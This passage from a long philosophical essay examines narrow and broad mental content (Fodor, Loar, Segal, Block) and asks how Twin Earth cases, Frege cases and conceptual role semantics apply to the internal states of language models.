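He also noted that the diagonal has a value only in worlds that contain the thought. The thought that someone is thinking is then true in every world where it has a value at all, though it ought to be false in a world without thinkers. If a model processes the sentence "No computation is taking place", the resulting state can only occur where a computation is taking place, so its diagonal is never true. Yet the sentence seems to describe a possible world perfectly well. (Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, avoids this by evaluating a thought in scenarios that need not contain it.)

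### What to hold constant

To fill in the rows, we have to recognize the same thought in different contexts. Stalnaker doubted that we can, because he thought we can't identify a belief independently of its content, and so can't ask what content the same belief would have had on Twin Earth. A researcher can identify an activation vector by its numbers without knowing what it represents, so the problem seems easy to solve for networks. But Block (1991), and later Block and Stalnaker (1999), argued that every obvious way of deciding what to hold constant gives the wrong result.

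Suppose we hold constant only the form of Oscar's thought, as if it were a sentence written in his brain. In some possible mental language, that sentence means that dogs have fur. The diagonal for "water is wet" would then be true in a world that contains nothing like water, as long as it contains furry dogs and someone who has that sentence in his head with that meaning.

Holding a vector fixed has the same result. Take a network with two hidden units whose activations are (1, 0) after "Water is wet" and (0, 1) after "Dogs have fur". If we swap the two units along with their weights, the new network gives the same output for every input, but its activations after "Dogs have fur" are (1, 0). The vector (1, 0) therefore occurs in contexts where it is unrelated to water. In a larger network, suitable changes to the weights could give almost any vector almost any role.

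Holding broad content fixed is too strict. If we consider only contexts in which the state represents H2O, the function always gives H2O and no longer covers the network on Twin Earth, which it was supposed to cover. Kaplan's treatment of names has a similar problem. As Chalmers explains, Kaplan regards a name's referent as essential to the name, so "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus in every context and have the same character. Kaplan accepted that his framework therefore can't solve Frege's puzzle about names.

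We want to include the twin's thought and leave out the thought about dogs, and we could do this by holding narrow content fixed. But then we would need to know the narrow content of the vector (1, 0) before we could choose the contexts we are supposed to use to work it out.

A more promising choice for a network is to hold all its weights fixed as well as the vector. This excludes the network with the swapped units or, if we allow for such symmetries, pairs the corresponding vectors. White similarly required that contexts for people contain a functional duplicate of the original thinker. Even fixing the weights may allow too many contexts, because a copy with a different tokenizer has the same weights, and if a community could exist whose library matched ours letter for letter but was about something else, its network would match ours too.

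White's account is also too strict in another way. Chalmers reports Block's objection that, on this account, two people can have thoughts with the same narrow content only if they are functional duplicates, and that all of a person's narrow contents seem to change whenever the person learns anything. Likewise, one more training step would change the narrow content of every state in a model, including states unrelated to the new text. A copy with its weights rounded to four bits would share no narrow content with the original.

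In a separate argument that he and Putnam developed, Block claims that ordinary learning changes narrow content. Twins grow up in different communities, one where "grug" means beer and one where it means whisky. At ten they are still internally alike, so their concepts have the same narrow content. By twelve, one has learned that grug is beer and the other that it is whisky. Block thinks their narrow contents now differ, although the twins have learned nothing unusual. The same could happen to two networks if their training texts were identical up to some point and then gave different definitions of "grug".

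A defender of Fodor's functions could answer that the twins' functions need not have changed. If the word still means whatever the surrounding community uses it for, then each twin's concept would stand for beer in one community and whisky in the other, and the twin who had learned the wrong definition would be mistaken. But someone who holds all the weights fixed cannot give this answer, because the two networks no longer have the same weights, and neither of their later states occurs in the other's contexts. The answer requires holding constant only some of a state's causal relations, such as the ones that make "grug" a word for a drink, and letting the others vary. If we choose those relations because they matter to the word's meaning, we are again relying on the narrow content we set out to find.

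## Why Fodor gave up narrow content

Fodor stopped defending these functions. In *The Elm and the Expert*, his lectures published in 1994, he argued that psychology can probably manage with broad content alone. Aydede and Robbins (2001), in *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?*, quote him as saying that the usual objections to broad content are unconvincing and concluding, "So maybe narrow content is superfluous".

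Lee (1995), in *Review of Jerry Fodor (1994), "The Elm and the Expert"*, lists three theses that Fodor wanted to hold together. The first is that psychological laws explain what people do by the contents of their beliefs and desires. The second is that content reduces to information, meaning causal or lawful connections between states in the head and things outside it. The third is that computations carry out the psychological laws, and a computation depends only on the form of the symbols in the head. The second thesis makes content broad, but the third makes the computations depend only on what is inside the head, so it is puzzling how they can produce behavior that makes sense given what the symbols are about. In 1987 Fodor had solved this by giving duplicates a content in common, but by 1994 he needed another answer.

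### A match that can fail

*Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 1997) reconstructs the argument Fodor had to defeat. If computations implement laws about content, then being in a certain computational state must guarantee having a certain content. But content is a relation to outside things, and nothing internal can guarantee such a relation. Fodor says that would be as if having ears guaranteed having siblings.

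Fodor replies that psychology doesn't need a guarantee that computation and content match. Its laws hold only when other things are equal, so the two need only match reliably, in our world and in worlds with the same laws of nature. The match may sometimes fail, as long as the failures are rare and follow no pattern. Fodor compares this to recognizing money. A forgery could look exactly like a dollar bill, but because the police catch counterfeiters, nearly everything that looks like a dollar bill is one, and a shopkeeper can rely on appearance. A brain that processes symbols by their form could likewise get their contents right nearly all the time.

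Twin Earth threatens the match between computational states and contents because Oscar and his twin have the same computational states with different contents. Fodor answers that the laws of nature rule out XYZ, so a psychology for worlds like ours can ignore it. He admits that this doesn't cover every twin case, since jade really is two different minerals. When such twins occur, a psychology that uses only broad content misses a generalization that applies to both. Fodor regards these cases as accidents and the missed generalizations as "spurious".

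Fodor could not say that elms and beeches never cause trouble. As *Deferential Concepts* (2000) points out, most of us can tell water from gin without help and would need a chemist only on Twin Earth, but someone who can't tell an elm from a beech needs help in an ordinary wood. Fodor's solution is to treat the botanist as an instrument. Lee explains that consulting an expert is like doing an experiment, because I deliberately put myself in a position where I will come to believe that a tree is an elm if and only if it is one. A cook who can't feel the difference between 60 and 70 degrees does the same with a thermometer. Putnam thought that experts help determine what my word "elm" means, whereas Fodor thought they only help me find out which trees it applies to.

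This doesn't remove the community's influence, though. I have to ask the botanist about "elms", and if my duplicate lives where people use that word for beeches, his botanist will direct him to beeches. Fodor can accept that our thoughts then have different contents, but he has to count our case as another accident.

### Is Oedipus an exception?

In a Frege case, two computational states have the same content. Oedipus wants to avoid marrying his mother, but he marries Jocasta, who is his mother. Schneider, in *Direct Reference, Psychological Explanation, and Frege Cases*, states the law Oedipus seems to break: other things being equal, people who believe they shouldn't marry Mother, and don't want to, will try to avoid marrying Mother. In terms of broad content, trying to marry Jocasta is trying to marry Mother, so Oedipus tries to do what he wants to avoid.

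Fodor keeps the law and treats Oedipus as a rare exception to it. He holds that people are normally in "epistemic equilibrium", meaning that they would act the same way if they knew all the relevant facts. If people often didn't know the identities that mattered to their plans, sensible plans would succeed only by accident. Sensible plans routinely succeed, so people must usually know these identities.

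Brook and Stainton object that this gives us a reason to think people usually know the identities, but no mechanism that ensures they do, in the way that the police keep counterfeit money rare. The only candidate they can think of is natural selection, but Fodor requires a mechanism that is at work now.

Aydede and Robbins think that even if Frege cases are rare, that alone doesn't make them exceptions to psychological laws. On most days the same laws cover Oedipus as everyone else, and the play works because he shares our psychology. To exclude him only when he marries his mother and kills his father, Fodor has to make full information part of acting normally. His argument for this assumes that you can't rationally choose A over B unless you believe that you would still prefer A if you knew all the facts.

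They reply with the example of a diabetic with a heart condition who needs sugar at once and has a potentially fatal allergy to mint. She can choose between orange candies, which contain cholesterol but certainly no mint, and green ones, which have a 10% chance of containing mint and a 10% chance of containing cholesterol. It is rational for her to take an orange one. Yet the chance that a green candy has neither ingredient is at least 80%, so she should think it likely that she would choose green if she knew all the facts. In a footnote, Fodor softened his premise to say that the strength of a preference should equal one's confidence that it would survive full information. The example counts against this version too, because her preference for orange is very strong but her confidence that it would survive is at most 20%.

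Aydede and Robbins also explain why rational plans tend to succeed without assuming that Oedipus is abnormal. Careful people have well-supported beliefs, which are usually true. Oedipus had a well-supported belief that happened to be false, and a psychology with finer contents can explain both why he acted and why his plan failed. They admit that this advantage depends on a workable account of narrow content, and that Fodor's old functions could not handle Frege cases involving proper names. Fodor therefore lost little on this point by giving the functions up.

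Segal (2009), in *Keep making sense*, also defends finer contents, but with a different kind of case. Suppose Oedipus wants to fly to Hesperus and believes that a ship is about to leave for Phosphorus. A law stated in broad content predicts that he will board it. If he doesn't know that these are the same planet, he misses a chance to get what he wants, but no disaster follows. Segal points out that we have no mechanism for discovering every identity that would help us. If we had one, a roulette player who wanted to bet on the winning number would tend to find out that it was 2. The point seems right, and it is harder for Fodor to answer than the original story, because missed chances are not rare.

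Almotahari and Gray have recently defended the exception strategy in *Frege Cases and Rationalizing Explanations*. An albino raven doesn't refute the law that ravens are black, because its genes are abnormal, and biologists keep the law because it belongs with many others about ravens. Suppose that Frederica wants her neighbor Stefani Germanotta to be happy. She believes that Lady Gaga is unhappy but does nothing, because she doesn't know that Lady Gaga is Stefani. Almotahari and Gray regard her as a similar exception in psychology, because her two representations of one woman lack the connection that such representations normally have. This gives Fodor a reason beyond rarity to treat her case as an exception. It doesn't rebut Segal, who denies that anything has gone wrong in someone who misses a useful identity.

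### Symbols in place of senses

Fodor accepts that Oedipus thinks of Jocasta in two ways. He holds that Oedipus has two symbols for her in Mentalese, the language Fodor thinks the brain computes in. The symbols have the same content but different forms, so the brain can treat them differently. That explains why Oedipus married her, but the explanation concerns the machinery that carries out psychological laws, not the laws themselves. Rupert defends a similar "quasi-syntactic" solution in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases* (2008).

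The drawback is that people are unlikely to share symbols. Many people believe that Hesperus shines in the evening, and we would like to say they think of it in the same way, but Segal doubts that their brains all contain a symbol of the same form. Aydede (1998), in *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles*, adds that Fodor himself required concepts to be shareable between people.

### Did he change his mind?

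Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, argues that Fodor's new broad content is very nearly his old narrow content. On Fodor's theory, a symbol's content depends on what would cause it. A cow on a dark night may trigger my symbol for horses, but only because horses trigger it. If horses stopped triggering it, cows would stop too, but horses could still trigger it if cows stopped. The right cause need never have occurred, which is how Fodor explains our having a concept of unicorns.

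But twins react to everything the same way. Oscar would apply his symbol to XYZ if he came across it, and his twin would apply his to H2O. Aydede concludes that, by Fodor's own theory, both symbols mean "H2O or XYZ".

To test this without a second planet, Aydede imagines that XYZ is possible and that two communities live in one forest but cannot reach each other. One has only H2O and the other only XYZ, and neither knows any chemistry. Fodor has suggested counting only the causes that people could actually meet. But then a taboo against crossing a mountain pass could change what a word means, and "unicorn" would have no causes to count, because nobody could actually meet a unicorn. Fodor also suggests that each community's symbol would follow its own liquid in worlds where people can tell the two apart. Aydede answers that people in those worlds have learned some chemistry and so react differently,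 which doesn't show how the two communities' present reactions depend on one another.

Brook and Stainton also find that the twins' contents differ if a symbol's actual causes fix its content, but not if dispositions do. Fodor prefers the dispositional account, partly because he thinks Swampman has thoughts from the start.

Aydede seems right that duplicates share this content, but it isn't quite the old function. That function could explain why Oscar is wrong when he calls XYZ "water", but if his symbol means "H2O or XYZ", he isn't wrong. However, the new content has truth conditions without needing a context.

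### Copies, further training and new surroundings

Aydede thinks we can have both kinds of content, depending on how much we hold constant, and he illustrates this with marine bacteria. In the northern hemisphere, tiny magnets inside these bacteria guide them down toward water with little oxygen. If we hold only the bacterium constant, the magnets carry information about magnetic north, since in the southern hemisphere they would guide the bacterium up into oxygen-rich water. If we also hold the hemisphere constant, they carry information about where oxygen is low.

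The same choice arises for a language model that receives only text. If we hold only the network constant, its "water" state carries information about tokens, not about any liquid. To connect the state to a liquid, we must also hold constant the habits of the people who write "water". Whether Fodor's match is reliable then depends partly on those habits.

Copying a network makes other twin-like cases ordinary, though it doesn't make XYZ any more possible. Suppose two shops use copies of one model with the same instructions, and each copy receives the message "Order 12 arrived broken, please refund it." The activations are the same, but the message is about a different order in each shop. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related dispute about self-knowledge. Some externalists dismiss unnoticed moves between Earth and Twin Earth as irrelevant, and Peter Ludlow objects that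 realistic cases are easy to devise. With networks, such cases arise without anyone devising them, because one set of weights serves many groups of people at once.

Laws stated in terms of broad content can survive this. Suppose it is a law that a system that aims to refund an order normally issues the command it represents as refunding that order. This law covers both copies, even though their orders differ. But Fodor can no longer dismiss what the copies have in common as an accident, because engineers who test one copy rely on the others to respond to the same tokens in the same way. The engineers can state this generalization in terms of weights and tokens, however, so it doesn't show that the copies share a narrow content.

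Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, fits Fodor's later view better than his earlier one, because a model's connection to things outside it can survive the weight changes that were a problem for the functions in his earlier view. A model that learns a new fact about water can still represent the same liquid. Fine-tuning can also change what a word refers to, for instance if a company calls its software "Elm" and trains a copy of the model on the manuals. This is not a twin case, because the weights change along with the content.

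The match is least secure when the surroundings change but the weights don't. If a town moves its Central Library to a new building after a model's training ends, residents who ask when the Central Library closes mean the new one, but everything the model has learned about the library concerns the old one. Such failures follow a pattern, because they affect any name that has come to refer to something else since training, and they accumulate over time. Fodor needs a mechanism that is at work now, so he can't appeal to training, which is over. A user's correction or a search engine could maintain the match, much as the botanist does for elms. But these are part of the deployment, and a copy with the same weights may lack them.

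Of Fodor's arguments, his treatment of Frege cases applies least well to language models. He expects these cases to be rare because agents who missed important identities would find that their plans kept failing, but a model can predict text well without acting on any plan. In the tests described earlier, models often failed when a question used a person's other name or reversed a fact they had learned. Those tests measured answers rather than actions, and they didn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. But failures that depend on the order of the terms in a training sentence are systematic, and Fodor can allow only unsystematic ones.

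His appeal to symbols, by contrast, works better for copied networks than for people. Two copies that process the same text have the same vectors, so they can share a way of thinking of Hesperus in the sense that Segal doubts two people can. Separately trained networks may have quite different vectors, and the objection is as serious for them as it is for people.

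## Loar and Segal: narrow content that already has truth conditions

Fodor's functions give a thought truth conditions only once a context is specified. Brian Loar and Gabriel Segal both tried to do without that step. Loar agreed with Putnam and Burge that belief reports capture broad content, but he thought beliefs also have narrow content with its own conditions for being correct. Segal thought ordinary content was already narrow.

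### What belief reports leave out

We normally report a belief with a that-clause, as in "Oscar believes that water is wet". In "Social Content and Psychological Content" (1988), Loar argued that these clauses are a poor guide to psychological content, the content that explains how a person reasons and acts. As Balog explains in *Introduction to Consciousness and Content*, Loar argued that the same clause can cover different psychological contents, and that different clauses can report beliefs with the same psychological content. Pitt, in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, describes Loar's example of the first case. Paul wrongly thinks that "cat" is the name of two kinds of animal, and his friends, who don't know this, report both sets of beliefs as beliefs about cats. Pierre's beliefs about London are another example. The second case arises when we say that Oscar has beliefs about water and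 his twin doesn't, although their beliefs have the same psychological content.

Loar also imagines a diary that could have come from either Earth or Twin Earth. An entry records that nobody swam that day because the water was too rough. We can't tell whether the diarist's thought concerned H2O or XYZ, yet we understand why the diarist didn't swim. Loar concludes that the explanation relies on a content we can grasp without knowing which planet the diary came from. The example shows that an explanation needn't use the whole broad content, but it doesn't show that the part we use is narrow, because we also assume that the diarist's neighbors used "rough" and "swimming" much as we do.

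A content has to specify how the world would be if the thought were right, and that-clauses seem to be our only way of specifying this. Loar answered that psychological contents have "realization conditions", which are the possible worlds where things are as the thinker conceives them. Each world has a marked person and time, so that thoughts about "I" and "now" have something to refer to.

Balog compares Loar's realization conditions with Fodor's functions, using the example of Bert, who thinks that arthritis can affect muscles. For the actual world, Fodor's function gives the disease of the joints that Bert's community calls "arthritis". Loar's realization condition requires a disease of both joints and muscles, because Bert's conception would be accurate only if such a disease existed. Loar thought Fodor's functions were too coarse. If a function gives whatever liquid is at the start of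 a certain kind of causal chain, it can't distinguish the thought that gin is delicious from the thought that vodka is. Balog points out that a defender of the functions doesn't have to describe them this way.

Realization conditions would suit the twin networks trained on Earth and Twin Earth. If a network's states amount to conceiving of water as a clear liquid that fills lakes, both planets satisfy the conditions, and we don't have to decide whether training or present use determines what "water" refers to. But we would still have to find out how the network conceives of water, and Loar thought that nobody could specify a narrow content from an objective point of view. On his view, we grasp it, if at all, by having the thought ourselves. A researcher studying activations has only the objective point of view, so if Loar is right, the weights could fix a narrow content that nobody could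 read from them.

Loar used this idea to answer an objection he called the Argument from Unmotivation. The objection is that facts about how a brain works internally never seem to justify saying that its states are about outside things, unless we add facts about how the brain is connected to them. Loar replied that we can know a thought's meaning directly, by reflecting on the thought as we have it, even if we could never infer that meaning from a physical description. Balog objects that what we know this way might still be a relation to outside things. That seems right, and it leaves Loar without a reason to think the content is narrow.

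Pitt thinks Loar conceded too much by letting one belief have two contents. In Pitt's version of the story, Paul believes that some cats are giant salamanders. Paul says that a cat is stalking crickets next door, and his aunt reports that he believes this. If her report is literally true, Paul believes that a mammal is next door, but he conceives of the animal as an amphibian. Pitt would say that her report is good enough for practical purposes but not literally true. Loar can reply that only the psychological content figures in Paul's reasoning, so Paul isn't irrational. Still, anyone recording a model's beliefs in Loar's way would sometimes have to list two incompatible contents for one state.

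### Content from conscious experience

In a later paper, *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content* (2003), Loar traced narrow content to conscious experience. He asked us to imagine a brain in a vat that matches yours and receives the same signals. It seems to see a lemon just as you do, although it has never come across one. According to Balog, what the two experiences share is that they purport to be of something. Loar called this feature "paint that points". In his account, the concept of a lemon gets its directedness from ways of perceiving lemons, and more abstract concepts get theirs from their connections to perceptual ones. Loar didn't return to realization conditions in this paper, so he explained where narrow content comes from without saying what its truth conditions are.

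Kriegel defines phenomenal intentionality as the directedness a mental state has purely because of its phenomenal character, meaning what it is like to be in that state. Horgan and Tienson used the idea in 2002 to argue for narrow content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. There is pervasive content that depends on phenomenal character alone.
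2. Phenomenal character depends only on what is inside the thinker.
3. There is therefore pervasive content that depends only on what is inside the thinker.

The conclusion follows, but both premises are controversial. Some philosophers think the character of an experience depends partly on the surroundings, which contradicts the second premise. Others think that what a state is like is independent of what it represents, which contradicts the first. Defenders support both premises with the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, but this will persuade only people who already find it obvious that the brain would share your experiences and many of your thoughts. The argument is also more plausible for visual experiences than for beliefs. To extend it to beliefs, some defenders claim that thinking has a phenomenal character of its own. Pitt agrees, and argues that Loar's account fails because it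 builds concepts out of perception.

If a language model isn't conscious, it doesn't follow from this argument that the model has no narrow content, because the first premise allows content to have other sources. But PhilPapers' *Phenomenal intentionality* attributes to proponents of the theory the stronger thesis that all original intentionality is phenomenal. "Original" means not borrowed from anything else's content. On that thesis, a model without experience has no content of its own, narrow or broad. Its states might still have borrowed content, as printed words do, but that content would depend on the people who wrote the training text or who read the output.

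If a model is conscious, its weights fix this sort of content only if they also fix its experience, and they may not if experience also depends on the hardware. Loar's version adds a difficulty for a model that receives only text, because the model's concept of a lemon would need to be connected to some perceptual experience, and it is unclear what that experience could be.

### Ghosts, phlogiston and a disputed illness

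Segal's *A Slim Book about Narrow Content* (2000) defends the more radical view that in 1750 both Oscar's word "water" and his twin's were true of H2O and XYZ alike. His argument starts with concepts of kinds that don't exist. The Fang people of Gabon and Cameroon, whom the anthropologist Pascal Boyer has studied, believe in *bekong*, ancestor ghosts who live in hidden villages. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. We can't explain what these people thought and did without attributing the concepts to them, but there were no ghosts or phlogiston to help give the concepts their content. Having a concept of a kind therefore doesn't require contact with samples of it.

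Segal extends this to kinds that do exist with the example of ME, or chronic fatigue syndrome, whose cause was in dispute when he wrote. In one possible future, doctors find that the symptoms have many unrelated causes and conclude that there is no such illness. In another, they find that one virus causes most cases. Before the discovery, a patient, Peter, hears from his doctor that he has ME, worries about it and takes time off work. Everything inside him at that point is the same in both futures.

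Segal gives three reasons to think that Peter has the same concept in both futures. The same psychological explanation of his behavior works in both. Whatever gives him the concept in the future without the virus, such as his brain states and his conversations with the doctor, is also present in the future with it. And a complete account of how he learned the concept in the future without the virus would also apply in the other. An externalist could answer that the absence of a virus is part of what gives him his concept in the future without one. Segal considers this coherent but implausible, since psychologists who study how children acquire concepts don't usually ask whether the concepts are empty.

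This is a good argument against the view that a concept's whole content depends on samples. As Segal accepts, it leaves open whether Peter's concept also has broad content when the virus exists.

To show that the extension is also narrow, Segal attacks Putnam's assumption that "water" already applied only to H2O in 1750. He adapts an example from Joseph LaPorte about heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Chemists classed it as a kind of water. But if they had first found it on another planet, where it filled the lakes and killed plants from Earth, they might reasonably have said that it wasn't water, so earlier usage hadn't settled whether it was. Segal calls Oscar's concept "dwater". It is true of H2O and XYZ, false of oil, and neither true nor false of heavy water. The example shows that the old word had unclear boundaries, but an externalist can accept this and still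 insist that XYZ was outside them.

### A private concept of arthritis

Segal treats Burge's patient in the same way. The patient has a concept of his own, "tharthritis", for which English has no word. It may mean roughly what "rheumatism" means, depending on what else he believes.

Segal's best argument concerns a man called Bert, who reads an expert's article and comes to think that "arthritis" covers aches in muscles as well as joints. Years later he reads a bad photocopy of the same article, misreads the word as "anthnitis", and learns that anthnitis is inflammation of the joints. He now believes that anthnitis is not arthritis. Bert got both words from the expert's one word, but he can't be using her one concept for both, since he thinks they stand for different conditions. The expert can't have had two concepts either, because she has never heard of anthnitis. So deferring to an expert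 isn't enough to give someone the expert's concept. However, Bert might have two ways of thinking of one condition, as Pierre has of London, and the expert might still determine which condition that is. Segal concedes that his argument doesn't rule this out.

His view makes ordinary conversation harder to describe. When the patient says he has arthritis in his thigh and the doctor says he doesn't, they seem to disagree. But if they are using different concepts, both may be right, and it is unclear why the patient should accept the correction and say he was wrong.

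Segal replies that a belief report can be true if its content is similar enough to the person's belief for the purpose of the report, so we can say that the patient believes he has arthritis without giving him the doctor's concept. He also replies that a concept can survive a change in its extension, much as psychologists say that a child's concept of belief develops into an adult's, so the patient can feel that he has kept the same concept. But this doesn't explain why he takes back a belief that may have been true. Segal could say that he takes back only a belief about the word. That fits the doctor's reply, which was about a definition, but the patient had gone to the doctor to find out about his leg.

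Suppose that a language model regularly applies "arthritis" to aching muscles. The model may have a private concept, or it may have the ordinary concept and apply it badly. Segal has no formula for finding a concept's extension, but he recommends the methods we already use with people, such as seeing what they apply the word to, asking for their reasons and finding out what would change their minds. If tricks of the light led Oscar to call oil "water", we wouldn't count oil as dwater, because he would stop calling it that once he noticed that it was black and smelly.

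We could test the model in a similar way. Suppose it says that a patient with a sore thigh has arthritis. In one conversation, we tell it only that the muscle is inflamed and the joints are healthy, and in another, we give it only the dictionary definition of "arthritis". If the medical facts alone make the model withdraw the word, it probably had the ordinary concept and was mistaken about the patient. If it withdraws the word only when given the definition, Segal could say that it had a wider concept and has replaced it with the ordinary one, at least for that conversation. We should also try a false definition, because accepting the true one means little if the model accepts any definition.

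These tests may not determine a single extension. The model might give the correct definition but still apply the word to muscles, or its answers might change with the wording of the question. We could then use the definition to fix the extension and count the applications as errors, or do the reverse. Segal allows that some concepts have no precise extension, and a model's concepts may be less precise than a person's. But duplicates with the same running state would respond identically to every test, so any extension the tests determined would be the same for all of them.

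Training adjusts a model's weights to match other people's usage, so a follower of Burge might reply that the model can't have private concepts. But this isn't quite deference, because training rewards the model for predicting text whether the writer is a rheumatologist or someone who makes the same mistake as Burge's patient. If most writers in the training data made that mistake, the model would learn it. The goal of training is also part of the model's history, so if that goal makes "arthritis" mean what doctors mean by it, externalism is true of the model. An internalist can appeal only to what training has left in the weights, such as a disposition to accept corrections from medical sources.

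Even a disposition to defer to other speakers may not settle what a word means. Segal imagines a man who divides his time between England, where a pie must have pastry on top, and the United States, where an open pecan tart counts as a pie. He would accept correction from a cook in either country, so his deference can't determine whether the tart is a pie. Few people are in this position, but any model trained on both British and American text is.

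### The words in the descriptions

The obvious way to state a narrow truth condition is to replace a broad word with a description. For "water", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests "clear, colorless, odorless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes", with "around here" implied. But "liquid" is a technical term, and "sky" and "lake" may be broad too. We could replace "lake" with "large body of liquid surrounded by land", but that uses "liquid" again. Each description may contain more words that a Twin Earth story would show to be broad.

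Mentioning words instead of using them doesn't help much. Segal considers "the disease called 'arthritis' around here". People also defer to experts about what counts as a disease, so we would have to write "the thing called 'disease' called 'arthritis'", which keeps hardly any of the concept's content. If we keep only "the thing called 'arthritis'", the description would also fit the concept of water on a planet where people called water "arthritis".

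Defenders of phenomenal intentionality have the same difficulty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the thought "that picture is crooked" is true if there is a unique visible object directly in front of me that is a picture hanging crooked. But what counts as a picture may depend on convention, as Burge claimed about sofas. Loar thought that even spatial concepts and the concept of a physical object refer partly in virtue of things outside the thinker, and he gave up trying to capture narrow content in descriptions.

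Segal avoids the regress, because if "liquid" and "lake" are narrow too, there are no broad words to eliminate. But he must then explain what makes Oscar's concept true of XYZ and false of oil. He leaves this to future science, and suspects the answer involves properties of the brain that nobody has yet thought of. He claims only that duplicates match in content if they match down to their elementary particles. Two machines running the same weights don't match that closely, so Segal could be right about people even if a model's weights didn't fix what its words mean.

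A person's chain of descriptions might end in how things look and feel, or in words for which no Twin Earth case can be constructed. If a model receives only text, its words "clear" and "wet" are connected only to other words, so its descriptions can have narrow truth conditions only if those connections are enough to supply them.

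## Whether relations inside a network can fix what its states mean

According to conceptual role semantics, a state gets its meaning from its connections with other states. Block (1986) defends a version of this view as an account of narrow content in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*. He compares a state's conceptual role, which is its part in inference and decision, to the culinary role of herring. Herring may occasionally amuse penguins, but that isn't part of their culinary role because it has nothing to do with what people eat.

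The theory works best for words like "and". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three rules for a mental symbol $*$:

1. Someone who believes $P$ and believes $Q$ is likely to come to believe $P * Q$.
2. Someone who believes $P * Q$ is likely to come to believe $P$.
3. Someone who believes $P * Q$ is likely to come to believe $Q$.

It seems reasonable to interpret this symbol as "and". If the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, they determine its whole truth table. The first rule makes $P * Q$ true when $P$ and $Q$ are both true, and the other two make it false when either of them is false. The symbol can't mean "or", because "it is raining or snowing" doesn't imply that it is raining. The rules involve only the thinker's own states, so duplicates share this meaning.

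### Which connections count

Such rules are much harder to find for "tiger". Block says the crucial question for his theory is when two roles are the same. If one person infers that an animal is dangerous from its being a tiger and another doesn't, do they mean different things by "tiger"? If every inference counts, learning anything about tigers changes the meaning of "tiger" and of every word connected with it. This consequence is called holism, and White's account of narrow content had a similar one.

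One could instead count only inferences that seem to follow from a word's meaning, such as the inference from "cat" to "animal", but "cat" and "dog" would then have the same role, because facts such as cats' ability to purr would be left out. Block prefers to speak of degrees of similarity between meanings rather than ask whether two meanings are the same. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) mentions another option, which is to count only the basic rules that explain a thinker's other uses of the word. Researchers could look for such rules in a network by checking whether a small set of circuits explains most of what it does with "tiger", though they may not find one.

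A further difficulty is that a thinker's actual inferences include mistakes. Block describes Kripke's example of someone who says that 57 + 65 = 5. This person may mean addition and be wrong, or may mean a function that agrees with addition everywhere else but gives 5 for these two numbers. Even if a network's weights made it answer 5 every time, we would still need a reason to call that answer an error.

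### From roles to reference

Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", which is to remove meaning's connection to the world and assume that what remains is still a kind of meaning. Subtracting color from redness, for example, doesn't leave colorless redness. Block considers this a dispute about words. He needs conceptual role only to help determine meaning. In his theory, a second factor, such as a causal chain, determines what a word refers to.

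Block does argue that conceptual role determines which kind of second factor applies. Kripke asks us to imagine that Moses was an Egyptian fig merchant who spread stories about himself and did nothing the Bible says he did. We conclude that Moses didn't do those things, but if the name worked like a description of the man in the Bible, we would conclude that Moses never existed. Block infers that our use of names makes a causal theory of reference true of them, and that conceptual role therefore fixes the function from contexts to referents.

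This would improve on Fodor's functions, which relied mostly on a separate theory of broad content. We could test a language model with similar stories about invented people, since it has probably read about Kripke's Moses. It might reason that a name belongs to whoever started the chain of stories, but we could learn from this how its names work only if its words for people and chains already had content. Even then, we would have to supply a context to get truth conditions from the role.

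### "And" in a language model

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply the theory to networks that have learned only from text. They argue that reference often contributes little to meaning. A country could make its postage stamps from clear glass or make them too small to see, and we would still recognize them as stamps because of how they relate to payment, letters and delivery. A model that predicts people will put stamps on letters to get them delivered has learned some of these relations. Piantadosi and Hill think a model can recover such relations from text because people used their concepts to write it, much as one can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They conclude that to find out what a model's internal states mean, we must look at how those states relate to one another, since the model's architecture, training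 data and objective don't settle it.

This is close to internalism, but Piantadosi and Hill also treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, so some roles may extend into the world. Other theories of inferential role are plainly external, such as Robert Brandom's, which grounds meaning in the norms of a community of speakers. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) applies his theory to language models. On that theory, identical networks could differ in meaning if their users followed different norms.

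Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means "and" only if it combines in the right way with symbols for "true" and "false". Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that this isn't enough. The letters P and Q in the rules for "and" stand for sentences, and the rules describe conjunction only if those sentences say something. An electronic AND-gate has the same structure, because it outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. But its 1s and 0s may stand for high and low voltage, or for bright and dim lights.

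The gate is ambiguous even if we know that its states stand for truth and falsehood. It computes "and" if 1 means "true", but "or" if 1 means "false", because its output is then "false" only when both inputs are. The three rules for $*$ avoided this ambiguity because they were about belief, and to believe something is to take it as true. To apply them to a network, we would first have to know which of its states count as accepting a sentence.

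Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's sentences are meaningless because the model lacks the intentions that give words a meaning, and they conclude that its "and" is meaningless too. A defender of conceptual roles can deny that the meaning of the sentences has to be settled first. Block points out that students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by using them to solve problems, without first defining any of them in terms from outside the group. Perhaps a network's sentences and its "and" likewise get their content together, from the whole system of relations.

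### Four cities and four coins

Two older arguments suggest that even a very large system of relations can't fix what a network's states mean. Suppose researchers label four of a network's states "Oslo", "Paris", "Rome" and "Cairo", and these states lie in that order along one direction in its activations, matching the cities' order from north to south. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, calls such a match a structural correspondence, which pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states match relations among the things.

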